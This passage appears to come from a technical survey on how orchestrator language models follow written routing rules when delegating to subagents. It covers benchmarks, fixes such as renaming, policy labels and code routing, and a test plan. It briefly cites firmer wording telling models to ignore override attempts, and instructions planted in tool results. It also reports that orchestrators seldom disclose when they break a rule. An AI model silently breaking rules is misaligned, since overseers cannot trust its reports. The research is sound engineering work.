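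*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. When a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. Compliance varied widely between kinds of rule and was lowest for rules about which tools to call.

| Rule in the system prompt | Average obedience |
|---|---|
| Call no tools at all | 53.2% |
| Call no tools except certain ones | 70.4% |
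| Don't call one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Call a tool only with permitted arguments or targets | 91.5% |

Models followed narrow rules much more often than sweeping ones. This is encouraging for the login rule, which is narrow, especially in Claude Code, where the choice of subagent is an argument of the `Agent` tool. Compliance also varied widely between models. On the three kinds of rule about which tools to call, GPT-5.4 complied every time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 82% of the time, and Qwen 3 235B about 41%.

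When McCauley and colleagues added firmer wording, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, average obedience across all kinds of system rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% on matched requests. For Qwen 3 235B, it rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. A still stricter version scored 85.0%, but it also required a scripted refusal, so models may not have broken the original rule more often.

Models were less reliable when the competing instruction was inside a tool result and conflicted with what the user wanted. They resisted it 69.6% of the time on average, although Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Subagents' reports reach the orchestrator as tool results, so a subagent's recommendation to send the next step to `security-auditor` could compete with a routing rule in a similar way.

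Some open models give the system prompt little priority. *Position, Role or Label?* tested what models do when a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicts with a later line from a user, a tool result or a saved note. Among cases where the model followed one of the two, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6 to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above users' messages, which probably explains part of the gap, though the models also differ in other ways.

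*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested whether an instruction gains authority from being in the system prompt, by comparing each conflict with one in which both instructions were in the user's message. Three of its eight models, including Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b, gave extra weight to the instruction in the system prompt. Three others, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed it less often than that comparison predicted. In these last three models, moving the login rule into the system prompt could weaken it.

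All these benchmarks test a rule against a conflicting instruction, but a subagent's name isn't an instruction. A user who explicitly asks for a forbidden tool gives the model a reason to break the rule, and some developers would want it to. The name `security-auditor` only suggests that the subagent suits the task. A model that follows a narrow tool rule about nine times in ten when a user asks it to break the rule would probably follow it at least as often when only a name favors breaking it, but nobody has measured that.

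When another influence does override a written rule, the orchestrator is unlikely to say so. *Position, Role or Label?* searched for phrases that flagged the conflict or hedged, and found them in at most 3% of any model's replies that followed one of two competing instructions.

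## Ways to make delegation follow a rule

An orchestrator rarely reports that it has broken a routing rule, so a developer who needs the rule followed must make sure of that in advance. Some of the remedies already described require access to the model itself. Su and colleagues trained their orchestrator to follow written preferences, and EscapeGuard, from *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, alters a model's attention as it runs. Most developers can change only the text the orchestrator reads and the code around it, but they can still choose how much of the decision to leave to the model.

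### Make the names agree with the rule

The cheapest fix leaves the whole decision to the model and removes the conflict. In the login case, the developer could rename `general-helper` and rewrite two descriptions:

```yaml
name: login-page-editor
description: Makes every change to the login page. The only
  subagent with permission to edit those files.

name: security-auditor
description: Reviews finished code for security flaws and
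  reports them. Does not edit files.
```

The checkbox request now matches the subagent named in the rule, and the second description gives the orchestrator a reason not to send an edit to `security-auditor`. The developer also has to update the name in the rule, which would otherwise refer to a subagent that no longer exists.

The habit experiments suggest that this could help a lot, since models made far fewer errors when the correct tool fitted their habits. But those models were choosing tools without a routing rule, and nobody has run the same comparison on models choosing subagents with one.

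Renaming works badly if `general-helper` has other jobs, because the new name would make the orchestrator less likely to use it for them. The developer could instead define two subagents with the same tools and permissions, one for the login page and one for everything else. A vague general-purpose subagent also causes errors in a long list. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), the most common error was routing specific requests to general-purpose agents, which accounted for 19% of all predictions with the full catalog.

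The amount of text describing each option also affects the choice. *Representation Affects Retrieval* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt contained the full instructions for some skills but only the names of others. Words shared between a request and the full instructions could lead the agent to the wrong skill, even when another skill's name matched the request. A developer who adds a long description to one subagent should therefore check that the orchestrator doesn't start giving it tasks meant for other subagents.

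Better metadata also does little about an orchestrator that prefers to work alone. For that, MadAppGang needed a routing table.

### Give each kind of subtask its own policy

General advice such as "delegate when it saves money" leaves the orchestrator to work out which parts of a job qualify. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) replaced it with a list that labels each kind of subtask "delegate", "decide case by case" or "keep".

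They derived the labels from recorded runs. An expensive lead model and a cheaper worker model first did the same tasks alone. Another model then divided the recordings into recurring subtasks, such as setting up a database or checking the finished program, and scored both models' work on each. For every subtask, they calculated

$$D = \delta \cdot \mathrm{Saving} - (1-\delta)\cdot \mathrm{Risk}$$

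Here the saving is the fraction by which the worker is cheaper than the lead. The risk is the midpoint between the average and the worst drop in quality when the worker replaces the lead. The developer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with higher values giving more weight to saving money. A subtask is labeled "delegate" if $D$ is at least 0.15, "keep" if it is −0.15 or less, and "case by case" in between.

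For server code in web applications, the worker was 77% cheaper and the risk was 0.34. When $\delta$ is 0.10, $D$ is 0.077 − 0.306, or about −0.23, so the lead keeps the work. When $\delta$ is 0.40, $D$ is about 0.10, so the lead may choose. When $\delta$ is 0.75, $D$ is about 0.49, so the lead should delegate.

Arya and Jain put the labels in the lead's prompt and tested them on new tasks from two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol was the lead and GPT-6 Luna was the subagent. On ViBench, where the task is to build complete web applications, GLM 5.2 was the lead and MiniMax M3 was the subagent.

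| Policy | Hand-offs, Terminal-Bench | Tasks passed, Terminal-Bench | Builds that used the worker, ViBench | Score, ViBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker available, no policy | 199 | 54.3% | 10 of 30 | 75.6 |
| $\delta$ = 0.10 | 0 | 54.3% | 10 of 30 | 65.4 |
| $\delta$ = 0.40 | 175 | 54.3% | 18 of 30 | 72.9 |
| $\delta$ = 0.75 | 287 | 60.9% | 19 of 30 | 78.5 |

The hand-offs on Terminal-Bench are some of the clearest evidence that a written policy can override a model's default. Without a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol used the worker in all 46 runs. At $\delta$ = 0.10, the policy labeled every subtask "keep", and the model never used the worker.

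GLM 5.2 was harder to move toward more delegation. At $\delta$ = 0.75, the policy assigned six of nine kinds of subtask to the worker by default, including page layout and server code, which almost any web application needs. GLM 5.2 still built 11 of the 30 applications entirely alone. Arya and Jain didn't systematically check whether it delegated the assigned subtasks in the other 19, so it's unknown how closely it followed the policy in those builds.

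The gains in quality are less certain than the changes in behavior. The rise from 54.3% to 60.9% on Terminal-Bench comes from three more passes in 46 runs, which could easily be luck. Delegation was also slower, because the lead waits for each report. The median task took 69 minutes at $\delta$ = 0.75 and 14 minutes when the lead worked alone. On ViBench, the policy beat unguided delegation by only 2.9 points and cost $0.08 more per application.

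This method would not have produced the login rule, because the formula includes cost and quality but not permissions. However, the labels are plain text, so a developer can overwrite any of them. Arya and Jain suggest doing so for sensitive work such as authentication, which a team might want the lead to keep regardless of the savings.

### Notes on when to avoid an agent

*MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used past runs, but to write notes about individual agents. It addresses what happens when a developer adds a new agent that the orchestrator knows only from its description.

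For each new agent, their system generates about 50 practice tasks to test its likely strengths and weaknesses. The orchestrator attempts each task four times. A model then turns the successes and failures into notes on which agents to use for a kind of task, which to avoid, and how to choose between similar ones. In the login case, one note might be to avoid `security-auditor` for edits because it lacks permission to save them.

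The orchestrator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, and the test was GAIA. With three agents and no notes, the system answered 44.8% of the questions correctly. With ten agents, it scored 42.4% without notes and 55.2% with them. When Shao and colleagues removed only the notes on what to avoid, the ten-agent score fell to 40.0%, so those notes seem to have mattered a great deal. However, this evidence comes from one pool size. With seven agents, the system scored slightly higher without those notes than with all the notes, 50.9% against 49.1%.

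These scores are for answers and don't show how often the orchestrator followed a note. Shao and colleagues report compliance only for a fallback that forbids it to call the new agent. They report that it never selected a banned agent, but don't say how many chances it had. Their proof that adding agents won't lower expected performance depends on the orchestrator obeying this ban, because the system must be able to exclude a new agent and carry on as before if every other update looks harmful. The proof also assumes that a new agent doesn't affect how well the existing ones work.

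The notes cost about $19.50 per new agent, and one model can use notes that another produced. With ten agents, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.8% using Qwen's notes and 62.4% using its own. But the notes can only cover what came up in the practice tasks. When the pool grew from five agents to six, the score fell by about a point, mostly because the orchestrator split tasks more finely and ran out of permitted tool calls. The practice tasks hadn't included a tight limit on calls, so the notes didn't cover this problem.

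### Separate finding from choosing

An orchestrator may identify every suitable option and still keep picking the same one. To address this, Blankenstein and colleagues split the decision into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns every tool that could do the job. Ordinary code then picks one of those at random, so a tool's wording and position can't give it an advantage at that stage.

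The test of the filter used 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Precision was 0.996, so almost every tool the filter kept was suitable. Recall was 0.886, so the filter dropped about one suitable tool in nine. Recall was highest (0.963) when four tools were suitable and lowest (0.772) when two were.

The filter and random choice reduced GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias, the average of its tool and position bias, from 0.380 to 0.094. One weather service still received too few calls, possibly because the model had trouble using it even when it was the only tool available.

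Random choice suits interchangeable tools but not the login case. If the filter kept both `security-auditor` and `general-helper`, random choice would follow the rule only half the time. A developer should replace the random step with code that picks `general-helper` whenever the request concerns the login page. This code should run before the filter, because no later step can restore a subagent the filter has dropped.

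Choosing in a separate step can help even when a model makes the choice. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open models tasks and the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills to the list. While working on the tasks, the models loaded 73.6% of the needed skills when there were no irrelevant ones and 27.4% when there were 1,000. When the same models only had to pick skills from the list of more than 1,000, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones. They could still recognize the right skills but often loaded none while working on the tasks.

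Telling the models to consider skills before starting recovered part of the loss. On ten of the tasks, with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they loaded 18.6% of the needed skills by default and 44.6% with the instruction. Selecting skills in a separate step beforehand, and showing the working model only those, raised the figure to between 50.4% and 61.1%, depending on the method. When Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant skills' names and descriptions with placeholders of about the same length, the models loaded 63.9% of the needed skills, so the length of the text alone didn't cause the problem.

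The separate step can omit needed skills, and it takes time. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, a model that selected from the whole list gave the working model an average of 1.78 of the 2.52 skills needed per task, and the working model had no way to get the rest. Selection took about 19 seconds, although the shorter list cut the total text the models processed by almost three-quarters. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* reports a similar tradeoff. A shortlist raised the share of correct predictions from 61% to 75% and cut absorption by general-purpose agents from 19% to 4%, but it caused misses on 9% of requests.

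A shortlist is hardly necessary for three subagents, but a developer with hundreds probably needs one and can write the routing rule into the step that produces the shortlist.

### Let code decide

The most reliable way to apply a rule is to take the choice away from the model. A developer can do this partially by blocking options, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent can still choose badly among the options that access controls allow. For example, if a hook in Claude Code refuses to start `security-auditor` for login work, the orchestrator could still pick `code-reviewer` or attempt the edit itself.

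Routing in code goes further and selects the destination:

```python
if kind_of_task(request) == "login page":
    destination = "general-helper"
else:
    destination = orchestrator_choice(request)
```

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) measured how much it matters whether a model or code makes the final choice. They simulated 50 users who each had a favorite skill for every kind of task, such as a preferred app for ordering coffee. A statistical program learned these favorites from feedback. In one version, Qwen3-30B received the program's estimates in its prompt and chose the skill. In another, the program chose, and the model only identified the kind of task and checked whether the user had asked for a skill by name. If so, that skill replaced the program's choice.

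The model picked the right skill 34.1% of the time when it had the estimates and the final say. When the program decided, accuracy was 84.3%. The estimates weren't a rule, so the 34.1% doesn't measure disobedience, but it shows that a model may give information in its prompt little weight when it is free to do so. The program alone reached 80.4%, and its accuracy dropped sharply on requests that named a skill, because it couldn't read them. When users' preferences varied from one request to the next, the gap was smaller, with 26.4% accuracy when the model decided and 46.2% when the program did.

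When the rule is written in code, the uncertainty moves to the step that classifies the request. If `kind_of_task` doesn't recognize a request for a "remember me" checkbox as a login change, the rule isn't applied. Checking which files a subagent is about to edit would be more dependable than interpreting the request, but that check happens after the orchestrator has chosen the subagent.

The other drawback is reduced flexibility. A request might involve both the login page and the billing system, and a table that assigns whole requests will send half of it to the wrong subagent. A user might also ask `security-auditor` to review the login page, which the developer never meant to forbid. Gan and colleagues' exception for named skills would handle that case, but it would also let users override the rule. Each new exception adds code to write and maintain.

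Existing tools provide some of this. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) reviews the documentation of four agent frameworks. LangGraph and CrewAI have components for conditional routing, and OpenAI's Agents SDK lets either the model or code direct the work. Microsoft has archived the fourth, AutoGen, whose documentation describes selection by a model. *Formal Skill* (2026) describes code that scores skills by task type and policy constraints, then attaches the selected ones to a subagent as it starts. For Claude Code, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a script or hook for any action that must happen the same way every time.

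### Rules in a hierarchy

A rule that works well in one session can work much less well in a hierarchy, where subagents start subagents of their own. Suppose a request passes through three levels, and each has to apply the rule. The chance that all three do is

$$P(\text{all}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)$$

where $A_i$ means that level $i$ follows the rule, and each later term is the chance given that the levels above followed it. If every level follows the rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Replacing the choice at one level with code that never fails would raise it to 81%.

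The levels' failures probably aren't independent, especially if the levels run the same model. Suppose that one request in ten concerns logins, and that every level gets those wrong and all others right. Each level still follows the rule 90% of the time, but all three now follow it on 90% of requests, compared with 72.9% if their failures were independent and 70% if they never coincided. The overall rate is better even though the rule fails on every login request, so a developer has to measure the whole chain on the requests that the rule is about.

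Correlated failures also make voting among several agents a less effective remedy. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated how often the majority would be wrong among nine agents that each err 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases and raises each agent's error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Part of the increase comes from the agents' average error rate rising to 26%. But nine independent agents with that rate would produce a wrong majority only about 5.7% of the time, so sharing the failures roughly doubles the figure.

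Mixing models from different companies might not help much, since models from five companies mostly favored the same tools in Blankenstein and colleagues' comparison. Voting also differs from a chain of delegation, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict how often a hierarchy would fail.

### A test that a developer can run

A developer can find out how often a particular orchestrator follows a particular rule by testing it, but not from the published rates. For the login rule, the test could start with 20 differently worded login requests and a few that only sound similar, such as a request to change the sign-up page. For each request, the developer records which subagent the orchestrator starts first, or that it made the edit itself, and can then stop the run.

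Tests of delegation should score the choice rather than the finished work. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of needed skills loaded by Claude Opus 4.6 from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

After a first set of runs with the ordinary setup, the developer changes one thing at a time:

1. Rename the options. Give the subagents bland names such as `agent-a`, and update the rule to match. If compliance rises, the old names were working against the rule. Doing the same with the descriptions tests their effect separately.
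2. Rotate the list, so that each subagent comes first equally often. With three subagents this takes three orders. If the choice follows the first slot, rewording the rule is unlikely to be the best fix.
3. Remove the rule. If the orchestrator sends just as many login requests to `general-helper` without it, the rule wasn't responsible for the good results.
4. Reverse the rule, so that it sends login changes to `security-auditor`. Suppose the orchestrator follows the original rule in 60% of runs and the reversed one in 98%. It can evidently read and apply a rule with that wording, so the missing 38 points reflect a preference for `security-auditor`. If its choices are the same under both rules, the rule may not be reaching the session that makes the choice.
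5. Repeat each run, because the same prompt can produce different choices. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If all of $n$ independent runs follow the rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 15% after 20 runs and 5% after 60. Repeats of one request count for less than new requests.
6. Retest after a model update, including updates that nobody announces. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely between runs of the same experiment. They had been calling a general address that always serves the latest version, and the company had replaced the model between runs. They had to collect all their DeepSeek results again.
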